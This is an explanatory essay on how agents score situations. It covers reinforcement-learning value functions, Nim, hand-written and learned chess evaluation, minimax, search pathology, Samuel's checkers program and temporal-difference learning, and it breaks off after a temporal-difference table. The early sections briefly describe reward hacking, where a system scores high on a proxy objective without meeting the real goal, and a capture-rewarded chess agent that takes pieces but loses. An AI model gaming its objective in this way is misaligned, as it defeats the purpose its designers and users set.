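# Hand-written, learned and user-derived evaluation functions for agents, with chess scoring and transit delay as examples

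## What it means for an agent to assign value to a situation

An evaluation function is a formula or program that takes a description of a situation and returns a number. An agent, meaning any system that chooses actions, uses these numbers to compare the situations its actions would lead to, then takes the action that leads to the best one. A chess program scores positions this way. A program that dispatches trains needs something similar to decide whether holding a train for a late connection leaves the network better or worse off. Poole and Mackworth justify such scores in *Agent Design Space*, a section of their artificial intelligence textbook, by saying that the only reason to choose one action over another is that it leads to a more desirable outcome.

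A programmer can write the formula for a situation's value by hand, a learning procedure can fit it to results, or someone can try to work out what users want and score situations by that. The rules of chess define winning, but there is no such definition of a good day on a bus network. An operator can instead use a proxy for what passengers want, such as average passenger delay (the total minutes by which passengers arrive later than planned, divided by the number of passengers).

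### The terms, with a robot that collects cans

Suppose the people in an office want the place tidy and buy a robot to pick up empty drink cans. The tidy office is the goal, meaning what the people who build or use a system want it to bring about, whether or not anyone has written it down. Nobody knows how to program "tidy", so the designer gives the robot an objective, a formal quantity to make as large as possible. Here the objective is the number of cans collected, minus a penalty each time the robot's battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. The can count is also a proxy, because it replaces a goal that nobody can measure directly. The count can go up while the office gets no tidier, and researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores high on its objective without achieving the goal.

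Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where the reward is a single number received after each step. Sutton and Barto (2018) give the example of a can-collecting robot in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*. The robot's battery is either high or low. At each step it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one or, when the battery is low, return to base to recharge. It receives a reward of +1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs out and it has to be rescued.

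A can today usually counts for more than a can next week, so the total includes a discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it γ times as much, the one after that γ² times as much. With γ at 0.9, a can on the third step and another on the fifth add up to 0.81 + 0.66, or about 1.47. The value function is the average of such totals over everything that might happen from a given situation onwards:

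v_π(s) = E_π[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | start in s ]

Here s is the situation, R₁ is the reward on the next step, and R₂ is the reward on the step after that. E_π is the expected value when the agent follows the policy π, its rule for choosing actions.

The dependence on π is easy to overlook. Take some invented numbers: a search finds one can per step unless the battery dies, it leaves a high battery high with probability 0.8, and a search on a low battery ends in a rescue, and a fresh charge, with probability 0.4. If the robot searches when the battery is high and recharges when it is low, then

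v(high) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.8 v(high) + 0.2 v(low)]

v(low) = 0 + 0.9 × v(high)

since the value of a situation equals the reward expected on the next step plus the discounted value of wherever the robot ends up. The solution is about 8.5 for a high battery and 7.6 for a low one. A robot that always searches, whatever the battery level, gets 5.5 and 3.0. It is the same robot in the same office with the same battery, and the situation is worth less because of what the robot goes on to do.

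The example also shows the difference between reward and value. Recharging earns no immediate reward. Suppose that waiting earns 0.2 of a can per step and leaves the battery unchanged. A robot with a low battery that compared only immediate rewards would wait forever, for a total of 2.0, even though a trip to the charger was worth 7.6. According to Sutton and Barto's opening chapter, *Introduction*, the practical difficulty is that the environment supplies rewards directly, but an agent has to estimate values, and keep re-estimating them, from what it observes.

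The equations are easy to solve when the only situations are two battery levels. A real office has far too many situations for that, because the position of every can, chair and person matters. The robot instead needs an evaluation function, a score it can compute on the spot to estimate a situation's value. The score might be its remaining charge minus the distance to the nearest can in view. A bad evaluation function and an objective that misses the goal are separate faults: either can occur without the other, and they have different remedies.

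### The designer's preference and the agent's reward

The people in the office want it tidy, but the robot receives only the rewards of +1 and −3, and anything the designer left out of those numbers plays no part in its training. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) formalises this separation. It describes a goal as a preference over histories (sequences of observations and actions). The preference may be held by the agent that maximises the reward, or by a designer who is separate from that agent. In the second case, the designer may observe more than the agent does. For example, an office worker can see the cans that the robot has pushed under a desk, out of range of its sensors.

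Can a reward always carry the designer's preference across? Bowling and colleagues prove that it can exactly when the preference meets five conditions. Four are the standard conditions for expected utility. The designer can rank any two prospects (indifference is allowed); the rankings never run in a circle; mixing two prospects with the same third one, at the same odds, never reverses their order; and for any three prospects in order, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. The fifth concerns time. Putting the same step in front of two histories must multiply the strength of preference between them by a fixed factor, which then serves as the discount for that step. When all five hold, the utility u of a history that begins with step t and continues as h breaks down as

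u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

and so a reward r for each step, added up with discounts, ranks everything as the designer would.

Bowling and colleagues show that a goal with a hard limit can break the mixing condition, and such limits are common in transport. A bus operator might want the lowest expected delay among plans whose expected load stays within 100 per cent of capacity. Plan A has 5 minutes of delay at 90 per cent load and plan B has 3 minutes at 110 per cent, so the operator ranks A above B. Suppose a coin toss each morning now decides between the chosen plan and plan C, which has 4 minutes of delay at 80 per cent load. Mixing A with C averages 4.5 minutes at 85 per cent, and mixing B with C averages 3.5 minutes at 95 per cent. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the operator prefers the one containing B. No sum of rewards can reproduce both rankings. The operator can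 still train an agent on a reward, but that reward will represent a slightly different preference.

Rewards are much easier to define in chess. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the natural rewards as +1 for winning, −1 for losing, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. The chapter warns against adding a reward for captures or for control of the centre, because the agent might then find a way to take pieces even if it loses the game. The designer should use the reward to specify the goal. Advice on how to achieve it, such as that extra pieces are generally useful, belongs in the agent's initial policy or initial value function, where experience can correct it.

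### An exact evaluation: the game of Nim

For some games the estimate can be perfect. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) explains that, because chess has no element of chance and no hidden information, every position is one of three kinds: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. Let f(P) be +1 if position P is won for the machine, 0 if it is drawn and −1 if it is lost. The machine computes f for each position it can reach in one move and plays the move with the highest f. Looking one move ahead is enough to ensure that it never turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. In the terms above, f is the value function for chess with undiscounted rewards when both sides play perfectly.

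Nim has such a function, and it is easy to compute. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from any single pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Bouton (1901), in *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory*, showed that the winner can be determined by writing the size of each pile in binary, lining the numbers up as if to add them, and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose if the opponent plays correctly. Otherwise the player about to move can win. There are no draws, so f only takes the values +1 and −1.

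In Bouton's own example a player leaves piles of 9, 5 and 12, and the opponent takes two from the first.

| | Player leaves | Opponent leaves | Player replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pile | 9 = 1001 | 7 = 0111 | 7 = 0111 |
| Second pile | 5 = 0101 | 5 = 0101 | 5 = 0101 |
| Third pile | 12 = 1100 | 12 = 1100 | 2 = 0010 |
| Ones per column | 2, 2, 0, 2 | 1, 3, 1, 2 | 0, 2, 2, 2 |
| f for the player | +1 | +1 | +1 |

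The opponent's move makes three columns odd, and cutting the third pile from twelve to two makes them all even again. Any move from a safe position leaves an unsafe one, because it changes at least one binary digit in only one pile. The other player can always make the position safe again by finding the leftmost odd column, picking a pile with a one in it, changing that one to a zero, and setting the digits to its right so that every column is even. This move is legal because changing the highest of these digits from one to zero makes the pile smaller. Since the piles keep shrinking and the empty table is a safe position, the player who keeps leaving safe positions clears the table.

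Safe positions in Nim are also rare. Of the 455 starting positions with three unequal piles of at most fifteen counters, Bouton lists 35 as safe. A first player who knows the rule wins from the other 420, or twelve in thirteen. Shannon mentions that by 1950 somebody had already built a machine that played Nim perfectly.

Chess also has an f, because one of the three answers is true of every position, but there is no known short way to compute it. A machine could in principle follow every line of play to the end and work backwards. However, Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves by White and Black, and 10^120 lines of play over a forty-move game. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would take more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Looking up the answer in a dictionary of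 positions would need about 10^43 entries. Computers have become vastly faster since 1950, but not by nearly enough to make either method practical.

Shannon thought that a simple exact formula would probably never be found, because the rules of chess are arbitrary and complicated. The mathematics of Nim gives this view some support. Nim is an impartial game, meaning that both players have the same moves available. The Sprague–Grundy theorem, summarised in *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022), shows that every finite impartial game is equivalent to a single Nim pile. The theorem does not apply to chess, because each player moves only their own pieces. Even for impartial games, the calculation may not be quick, since finding the winner in games such as Node Kayles is, in general, a very hard computing problem.

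A chess program has to use an approximation, such as Shannon's weighted count of pieces and positional features. Shannon did not see its sliding scale as a defect, because between players who make mistakes, being a queen ahead is better than being a pawn ahead. If both players had the exact evaluation function f, one would resign or they would agree to a draw before anyone moved.

### Who fixes the goal, and where the estimate comes from

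A short rule for scoring positions can still be hard to learn from play. Zhou and Riis trained a system on Nim in the style of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The system managed small boards, but on larger ones its value network, the learned part that scores positions, often did no better than guessing. They found that it could handle fewer than ten piles, where they would have expected fifty or more. Their explanation is that the winner in Nim depends on whether certain counts are odd or even, which is hard to learn from partial information. If one pile is hidden, the remaining piles carry no information about who is winning, whereas half a chessboard usually carries some. The finding applies to general-purpose networks, and Zhou and Riis suggest building the mathematics of such games into the system as one solution.

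The goal in those experiments was the same as Bouton's, to take the last counter, and only the source of the estimate had changed. People who ask whether an agent's values are "hard-coded or learned" tend to confuse where its estimates come from with who decided its goal. *Agent Design Space* separates the two, with one scale for whether an agent's knowledge is given or learned and another for the goals or preferences it serves. Combining the two questions gives a small table.

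| Who fixes the goal | Someone writes the estimate | A procedure fits the estimate to data |
|---|---|---|
| The rules of the game | Chess with piece values chosen by a programmer; Bouton's rule for Nim | Chess with weights fitted to the results of games |
| The designer or operator | Transit: the operator chooses average delay, and a planner writes a formula to predict it | Transit: the operator chooses average delay, and a model fitted to past journeys predicts it |
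| The users | Transit: passengers' choices or answers determine what counts as a good service, and a planner writes a formula to predict how a timetable will do on it | Transit: passengers' choices or answers determine what counts as a good service, and a fitted model predicts how a timetable will do on it |

A chess program with a learned evaluation function learns to estimate a goal that the rules fix, whereas a user-derived function for a transit system requires someone to infer the objective itself. A transit agency's learned model of delay, however sophisticated, would still belong in the middle row, because the agency chose delay as the objective. Poole and Mackworth note that, when they wrote, Google Maps assumed that every user wanted the shortest travel time, though some might care more about the view or about avoiding a relative's house.

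The distinction between the bottom row and the other two also separates academic fields. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as maximising a known reward function that comes from outside. An economist usually starts with people's choices and tries to recover the utility behind them. This requires deciding whose preferences to recover, a question that doesn't arise in chess. Poole and Mackworth point out that a patient, a doctor, whoever pays and society at large may all want different things from the same diagnosis. Passengers, drivers and taxpayers may also want different things from a bus service.

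The rows differ in how errors can be detected. A chess program that misjudges positions loses games, which can be counted. A transit agency can similarly check its predictions of delay against the delays its passengers experienced. But even a complete record of delays wouldn't show whether delay was the right thing to predict.

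## Hand-written scoring of chess positions

### Shannon's formula

Since nobody knew an exact evaluation for chess, Shannon offered an approximate one that a programmer could write straight into a machine:

f(P) = 200 ΔK + 9 ΔQ + 5 ΔR + 3 (ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5 (ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1 ΔM + further terms

The sign Δ means White's number minus Black's, so a positive total favours White. K, Q, R, B, N and P are the numbers of kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, except in f(P), where P is the position. The weights 9, 5, 3, 3 and 1 are the traditional piece values, measured in pawns.

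The next group of terms penalises weak pawns. Doubled pawns (D) stand one behind the other on the same file (column). A backward pawn (S) has dropped behind its neighbours, so they can't protect it, and an isolated pawn (I) has no friendly pawns on the files beside it. Each of these lowers the score by half a pawn. Mobility (M) is the number of legal moves a side has, and each extra move adds a tenth of a pawn.

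The king is worth 200 points so that the sum accounts for checkmate. This value only has to exceed the largest possible total for everything else. A player who had promoted all eight pawns to queens would have 103 points of other pieces, so 200 is enough.

Suppose White has a rook where Black has a bishop and a pawn, everything else is level, one of White's pawns is isolated, and White has eight more legal moves than Black. The score is

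5 − 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3

or a little more than a pawn in White's favour. But the formula would give the same 1.3 whether Black's extra pawn was still on its starting square or one step from becoming a queen. Shannon was open about this sort of thing. He wrote that such principles generalise from many games, have only "a kind of statistical validity", and can probably all be contradicted by particular positions. He called the 0.5 and the 0.1 his own rough estimates. An appendix lists more features that a serious program should count, among them advanced knights, rooks on files without pawns, and attacks on the squares around the king. Shannon thought that experiments should settle their weights.

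### Minimax and quiet positions

Shannon proposed that a program playing White look more than one move ahead and assume that Black will always choose the move that is worst for White. This procedure is called minimax. A program that only applied the formula to every position it can reach in one move and picked the highest score would ignore Black's reply.

Kaindl's *Minimaxing* (1988) gives a small example in which each side has two moves to choose from. The program looks three half-moves ahead (White moves, Black replies, White moves again), scores the eight resulting positions, and works backwards from those scores.

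| White's first move | Black's reply | Scores after White's next move | White would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | +3 or −2 | +3 |
| A | second | +4 or +9 | +9 |
| B | first | −2 or −1 | −1 |
| B | second | +4 or −5 | +4 |

After move A, Black chooses +3 over +9. After move B, Black chooses −1 over +4. White therefore plays A, which is worth +3. The +9 doesn't affect the decision because Black would never allow it.

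The program can also skip scoring some positions without changing the answer. Once it has found the +4 in the second row, it can skip the +9, because this reply gives White at least 4 and Black already has a reply that gives White only 3. The −1 in the third row already makes B worse than A, so the program can ignore the fourth row. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, reduces the number of positions to score here from eight to five.

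This method depends on the final scores, which are unreliable if the search stops halfway through an exchange. Shannon's example is a trade of queens. When White's queen takes Black's, White is nine points ahead for one half-move, until Black recaptures. If the search stops before the recapture, the program counts a queen it is about to lose, and it may reject a much better move for a routine trade.

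Shannon's remedy was to apply the score only in quiet positions. He sketched a test that treats a position as unsettled if a piece attacks a more valuable one, if a piece has more attackers than defenders, or if there is a certain kind of check. The program would follow a line of play until it reached a quiet position, looking at least two moves ahead and at most about ten. Later programs mostly used a simpler method, which Kaindl describes. After the normal search ends, they continue by looking only at captures. This is called a quiescence search.

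The remedy also determined which features belonged in the formula. Shannon wanted the score to measure advantages likely to last beyond the moves the program searched, such as an opponent's damaged pawn formation. He left out tactics like discovered checks because the search would work through them move by move.

### Does mobility win games?

Shannon had guessed that a legal move was worth a tenth of a pawn. In *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950), the psychiatrist Eliot Slater counted each player's legal moves over the course of 78 decisive tournament games that had ended by the 40th move. Both players' totals rose as the pieces came out and fell as they were exchanged, and the eventual winners had an advantage in mobility that kept growing.

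One obvious explanation is that the winners simply had more pieces, and more pieces have more moves. Slater dealt with this by taking 380 games in which neither player had won material by the 20th move. For these he compared the difference in mobility, M, scaled to run from −1 to +1, with the average result, counting a White win as +1, a draw as 0 and a Black win as −1. The points lay close to a straight line:

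average result = 0.086 + 1.658 M

An M of 0.1 in White's favour, a modest lead in mobility, gives about +0.25. In Slater's games an extra pawn for White at move 20 was worth +0.27, so the two advantages were associated with about the same success.

Mobility was much weaker at predicting single games. Slater gives an error of 89 points per hundred games for random guesses, 63 for predictions from mobility, and 55 for predictions from mobility and material combined. The 89 makes sense if calling a win a draw counts as an error of one point and calling a win a loss counts as two, since random guesses among three equally common results would then be off by 8/9 of a point on average. On that reading, the two features together removed less than 40 per cent of the error, and Slater called the efficiency "rather low". No formula could have removed all of the remaining error, because the players sometimes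 lost won positions and won lost ones. Slater put the error from this source at 40 points per hundred in the games that the world champion Alexander Alekhine had annotated.

There is a reasonable argument that mobility causes winning rather than just accompanying it. Checkmate leaves the losing side with no legal moves, a series of checks is dangerous because it leaves hardly any, and a player whose pieces move freely can bring them to an attack faster than the other side can defend. But Slater's figures don't establish this, because they come from masters' games, and a master who plays well tends to get active pieces, a safe king and the win together. Slater held material level but not the skill of the players. He also found a correlation of 0.83 between mobility and control of space in the opponent's half of the board, so a regression on one would largely capture the effect of the other.

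The distinction matters once a program starts choosing moves to raise M. Bringing the queen out early might add a dozen legal moves, worth 1.2 points in Shannon's formula, but the opponent can then develop pieces while attacking it. Masters rarely do this, so their games provide little evidence of how often it would fail. The direct test is to have programs with different mobility weights play each other. Slater suggested only that a machine maximising its mobility might play tolerably.

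### Deep Blue and Stockfish

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with an evaluation function of the same basic design as Shannon's, a sum of weighted features, but with far more features. Its chips could detect about 8,000 patterns, and its designers could set 8,150 parameters.

Some of Deep Blue's many values came from its detailed rules for rooks. Shannon had given a rook five points and suggested a bonus for standing on an open file. Deep Blue scored each file on five features: whether it held an enemy pawn, what kind of obstacle stood in the way (four types), whether it held a friendly pawn, how close it was to the centre (four levels), and how many rooks the side had there in front of its own pawns (none, one or two). That makes 2 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 192 combinations for each side, each with its own value. A rook behind a pawn that was about to capture another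 pawn got about half the credit for an open file, because the file might soon open. The designers considered this rule critical in the second game against Kasparov.

Some weights in Deep Blue also depended on the rest of the position. An exposed king matters when the board is full of attackers but hardly matters when most of the pieces are gone, so the program scaled king safety by the material left. This made it tend to exchange pieces when its own king was less safe than the opponent's, without an explicit rule for doing so.

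The team set most of the weights by hand, but checked some of them with automatic tools. One tool adjusted a feature's weight step by step. If the weight never settled, the team assumed that the feature needed more context. The features they then reworked included mobility, king safety and rooks on files. A second tool compared the program's preferences with those of expert players and showed that the hand-set weights for the pawns sheltering the king were consistently too low. The team raised them before the 1997 match. Murray Campbell, one of the builders, recalled in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* that after the 1996 match the team had doubled the size of the system and added much more knowledge of what makes a position good or bad.

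Stockfish, a free chess program maintained by volunteers, extended this approach in what became known as its classical evaluation. Its terms were mostly of the kinds listed in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Evaluation*, such as material, a value for each piece on each square, pawn structure, mobility, king safety and space. Most had two weights, one for the middlegame and one for the endgame, and the program blended the two according to how many pieces were left. If a pawn with a clear run to the far side counted 0.3 in the middlegame and 0.9 in the endgame (invented numbers), it would count 0.6 halfway between. Blending avoids a sudden jump in the score at the supposed start of the endgame.

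Stockfish's volunteer developers tuned its hand-written evaluation mainly through test games. When someone proposed a change to a term or a weight, the old and new versions played thousands of fast games against each other, and the developers accepted the change if the new version did better. People still chose which features to count, but the weights increasingly came from game results. The developers have since replaced the hand-written evaluation with a learned one.

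### Losses beyond the horizon

A quiescence search deals with captures that are under way when the main search stops, but it does much less about a loss that develops slowly. In the 1970s Hans Berliner, a chess master who wrote chess programs, described how a program can make its position worse by postponing such a loss until it falls outside the search. He called this the horizon effect.

Suppose White's bishop is trapped in a corner, Black's king needs one move to get next to it and another to take it, and White's program looks four half-moves ahead. If White plays a harmless move, the king approaches, White moves again, and the king takes the bishop, so the score drops by 3. But if White pushes a pawn that attacks something valuable, Black has to spend a move taking the pawn. White then moves again and the king approaches, but the search ends before the king takes the bishop, so the score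 drops by only 1.

The program gives up the pawn. On the next turn it faces the same choice and gives up another pawn if it has one. When it runs out of delaying moves, it loses the bishop anyway and is down five points instead of three. Following captures past the end of the search doesn't help here, since it is White's turn in the final position and White has nothing to take. Shannon's test for quiet positions would detect the attacked bishop, though a longer series of delaying moves could defeat that test too.

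This fault comes from the score and the search together. The score counts a doomed bishop the same as a safe one, and the search then looks for ways to reach a position where the score makes that mistake. Searching deeper moves the horizon further away but doesn't remove it, and some losses are a very long way off. Futility Closet's *Looking Ahead* (2022) quotes Jonathan Schaeffer on a game that his draughts program Chinook played against the champion Marion Tinsley. Chinook was searching 20 moves deep and scored itself as ahead. Tinsley knew one move after Chinook's mistake that he was winning. According to Schaeffer, Chinook would have had to search 60 moves ahead to find that its tenth move lost. The score was wrong about a position and the search was too short to correct it, but no delaying moves were involved.

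Deep Blue searched some lines of play more deeply than others. When a side had only one good move or faced a serious threat, the program searched that line further. In one position from the 1997 match, the software part of the search went at least 8 half-moves deep everywhere and as far as 23 along forcing lines. Including the search done on the chips, the designers estimated that the maximum depth was between 29 and 39 half-moves.

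### When looking further makes play worse

All of this assumes that more search is better, which is plainly true in chess. Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other, using the same evaluation function but different search depths. According to Kaindl, each extra half-move of depth added about 250 points on the Elo chess rating scale, which means scoring roughly four points out of every five against the shallower version. The version that searched eight half-moves ahead beat the seven-half-move version by 16½ to 3½.

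Surprisingly, Dana Nau and Don Beal independently found games in which a deeper search leads to worse moves, an effect researchers call search pathology. In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) showed that infinitely many such games exist and that decisions in them become increasingly random as the search deepens.

The standard example is a game invented by Judea Pearl. Each square of a large board is marked at random as a win for one player or the other. The first player cuts the board into vertical strips, keeps one and discards the rest. The second player does the same with horizontal strips. They alternate until one square is left, and its mark decides the winner. A natural evaluation function is the share of the remaining squares that favour the player about to move.

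Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, simulated 3,200 of these games with five choices per turn and seven moves left to play. In each one the program had to choose between a winning move and a losing one, so a coin toss would be right half the time. He then repeated the experiment, changing only how the squares were marked. He attached a random +1 or −1 to every move and marked each square by the sum along the path leading to it, rather than independently, so that neighbouring positions had similar prospects.

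| Half-moves searched | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, independent squares | 59.4% | 56.6% | 55.9% | 55.5% | 53.8% |
| Correct choices, similar neighbours | 96.9% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

When the program searched six half-moves ahead, it was always right in both games because it could work out the result for certain. In shallower searches, each extra half-move made it worse at Pearl's game but usually better, and never worse, at the other.

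The reason is the way minimax combines independent scores. If a game has two moves at every turn, and each position at the end of the search has an independent 50 per cent chance of getting the top score, then where White chooses, White needs only one top score out of two, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.5² = 75 per cent. Where Black chooses, both options must have the top score before White is sure of it, which lowers the probability to 0.75², or 56 per cent. Each further pair of turns raises it, first to 65 per cent, then to 77 and then to 90. With a deep enough search, nearly every move open to White gets the same top score, and the program might as well pick one at random.

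With two moves per turn, any starting chance above about 38 per cent, not just 50 per cent, drifts up towards certainty, and any chance below 38 per cent drifts down towards zero. The threshold falls as the number of moves per turn increases, which is why Nau could prove that pathology occurs once there are enough moves to choose from. His theorem assumes that every position has the same number of moves, that no game ends within the search, that every position has some chance of the top score, and that each position's score depends only to a limited extent on the scores of others at the same depth. These conditions aren't necessary for pathology, since Pearl's game is pathological without satisfying all of them.

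Nau's explanation for why this doesn't ruin chess programs is in the second row of the table. A chess move changes one or two things on the board, so positions that are close together in the search tend to be good or bad together, and the errors in their scores tend to be similar. Kaindl makes the same argument, saying that if one player has twice as much material as the other, it is absurd to treat the values of the positions that follow as random. He also cites Beal's check on the ending of king and pawn against king, where a complete database gives the true result of every position. Beal found that positions with the same result clustered enough to make looking ahead beneficial.

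Pearl offered another explanation. In his model, search avoids pathology only if the evaluation function's error falls by more than half with each extra level, which is a demanding condition. But if some games can end early, the search reaches positions whose result is certain, and the pathology disappears. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* likewise reports that pathology disappears once the probability that a position ends the game passes a threshold. I doubt early endings are the main reason chess avoids pathology.

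Kaindl reports that in the tournament program Merlin, positions where the game had actually ended usually made up less than 0.1 per cent of those searched. He points out that looking ahead helps even when the search reaches no such positions.

Pearl argued that minimax amplifies errors in chess too, but that other benefits of searching hide the effect. One of his reasons was that a single bad move can spoil almost any chess position, so neighbouring positions are less alike than they look. Kaindl replied that most positions in a real search already favour one side so heavily that one bad move can't spoil them.

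*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) provides some evidence on this. Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled chess positions and used deep Stockfish searches to estimate what share of the alternatives to the best move would change who was winning. In 40 to 50 per cent of the positions, more than 90 per cent of the alternatives did. Later in the game, the positions fell into two groups, one where almost all the alternatives changed who was winning and one where almost none did, so Pearl and Kaindl may have been describing different kinds of position. The figures probably overstate the support for Pearl, because the method ignores draws and counts a drop in evaluation from slightly above zero to slightly below it as turning a win into a loss.

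Similar neighbours explain why deeper search does no harm, but not why each extra half-move adds 250 Elo points. The gains in Nau's second game were small. Kaindl attributes the rest to tactics. A pawn that attacks two rooks at once will win one of them, but a score that only adds up pieces doesn't change until the rook is captured. Searching two or three half-moves ahead reveals the capture. Forced sequences matter much less in backgammon, where Berliner's very successful program relied mainly on knowledge and hardly on search.

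Pathology does occur in some positions in real games. In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues found it in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle, and concluded that it is more common than people had thought. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan's summary of that work, the risk is highest when there are many moves to choose from, neighbouring positions differ a lot, and the score takes only a few distinct values. Scoring in tenths of a pawn, as Shannon did, gives some protection against the last of these because it makes ties less likely.

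### What hand-written scores are good for

A hand-written score needs no data. Shannon wrote his from what chess players already knew, before any machine had played a game with it. Anyone can also read a hand-written score. If a program keeps doubling its own pawns, the programmer can look up the penalty for a doubled pawn and raise it. Shannon noted that the same few numbers control a program's style, so high weights on positional weaknesses produce a patient positional player.

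These advantages shrink as the score improves. Most of Deep Blue's 8,150 parameters stood for features of a chess position. There were too many to set one at a time, so the team wrote a separate program to set related values in groups. Changing one weight can also mean that others need adjusting, because the features overlap. Given Slater's 0.83 correlation, a bonus for space and a bonus for mobility may count much the same thing twice.

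Even a strong scoring function doesn't fully separate winning positions from losing ones. Nguyen and Ramanujan compared Stockfish 13's scores without search against the results of a 20-half-move search, and the scores of winning and losing positions overlapped considerably, especially in positions that came from strong play. That version already used a neural network alongside its hand-written terms, so the overlap can't be attributed to the hand-written terms alone. Kaindl adds that a single number doesn't indicate how reliable it is, so the search treats a score of 1.3 the same way in a quiet endgame as in the middle of a wild attack.

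Shannon thought the machine's chief weakness was that it wouldn't learn from its mistakes. It could lose the same way repeatedly and would improve only when somebody rewrote the program. He suggested having a second program vary the terms and weights and keep whichever won the most games, but thought the methods he knew of in 1950 weren't very practical.

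## Scoring functions learned from the results of games

### Samuel's checkers program

Within a decade of Shannon's complaint that a chess program would never learn from its mistakes, a checkers (draughts) program was learning from its own. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), by Arthur Samuel, described how the program changed the weights in its scoring formula as it played. Samuel, who worked at IBM and was not a very good player, reported that the program could learn to beat him after eight to ten hours of machine time.

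The program chose moves much as Shannon had proposed, with a minimax search that looked at least three moves ahead. To learn, it also had to detect wrong scores, but in the middle of a game it could check them only against the same formula that the learning was meant to improve.

Samuel used the fact that the scoring formula matters less the further ahead the program looks. A score found by searching ahead is therefore usually a little more accurate than one calculated directly from the current position, so the program can correct the direct score towards the search score.

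Samuel had the program play both sides, as two players called Alpha and Beta. Only Alpha learned during a game. At each turn, Alpha compared the score it had given its previous position with the look-ahead score of the current one. Suppose Alpha had scored a position at +4, from +6 for mobility and −2 for a weak back row, and the later look-ahead score was +9. The difference, which Samuel called delta, is +5. The earlier score was too low, so mobility probably deserved more weight and the back row less.

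Instead of applying such corrections directly, Alpha kept a running correlation for each feature between the sign of the feature's contribution and the sign of delta. The feature with the highest correlation got the maximum weight, and the others got smaller weights based on powers of two. For example, a feature whose correlation was between three and four times another's got eight times (2³) the weight. If a correlation turned negative, Alpha flipped the feature's sign. Alpha used 16 of its 38 features at a time, and a feature that repeatedly had the lowest correlation went to the back of the queue of unused features.

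Beta kept the same weights for a whole game and took over Alpha's if Alpha won. After Alpha lost three games, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, a crude way to escape a set of weights that every small change made worse.

In the first 28 games Alpha won 16 and lost 12. Alpha's play was extremely poor for seven games, "tricky but beatable" by the third group of seven, and better than average by the end. It was also erratic, and at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point. One cause was that an opponent's blunder raised delta, which the program treated as evidence that its own formula was good. Samuel made the corrections smaller when delta was positive and brought in new features less often, among other changes. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, though Beta also adopted Alpha's weights less often, partly because of a programming error.

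### The sign that Samuel fixed by hand

The program never adjusted one term, the difference in the number of pieces. Samuel fixed it by hand and gave it a positive sign, so having more pieces than the opponent always counted as good. He called the sign "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". With the sign reversed, he wrote, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving pieces away.

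A footnote gives another reason for keeping the piece term fixed. Alpha learned by making its direct scores agree with its look-ahead scores, and a useless formula can achieve perfect agreement. If the score were the number of squares on the board, it would be the same before and after every search, so Delta would always be zero and Alpha would have nothing to correct. Agreement is useful only if at least one part of the score is tied to winning, as the piece term was.

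Piece count is only a stand-in for winning, which in checkers means leaving the opponent without a move. Samuel had the program test for that separately. He found that knowing a position was won didn't guarantee progress. With two kings against one, nearly every move keeps the win, so a program that had memorised all those positions as wins had no basis for choosing the move that finished the game. He fixed this by reducing a score slightly for each move it was passed back through the search, so that a quick win scored higher than a slow one. Several of his early attempts at learning had failed because they lacked this "direction sense". The discount rate γ has the same effect in reinforcement learning.

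Eight years later, Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that adjusting the weights had improved the program's play quickly, but that the improvement then levelled off. He blamed the hand-written list of features. The world's best checkers players had advised on it, but they mostly could not explain their knowledge in a form he could program. He also concluded that adding up features was wrong in principle, because the value of one often depends on another, so he replaced the sum with tables that scored features in combination. He made no progress in getting the program to generate its own features. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four of his mail games against the program.

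### Temporal-difference learning

Richard Sutton turned Samuel's idea into a general method in 1988 and called it temporal-difference learning. The program moves its estimate for each position towards its estimate for the next one, and when the game ends it uses the actual result:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

V(s) is the current estimate of the value of position s, s′ is the next position, and r is the reward received in moving from s to s′. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The bracketed term corresponds to Samuel's delta.

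In this example, a game always passes through positions A, B and C and then ends. A win earns 1 and a loss 0, there is no discounting, and α is 0.5. All three estimates start at 0.5. The program wins three games and then loses one.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After a win | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| After a second win | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| After a third win | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
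| After a loss | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.47 |

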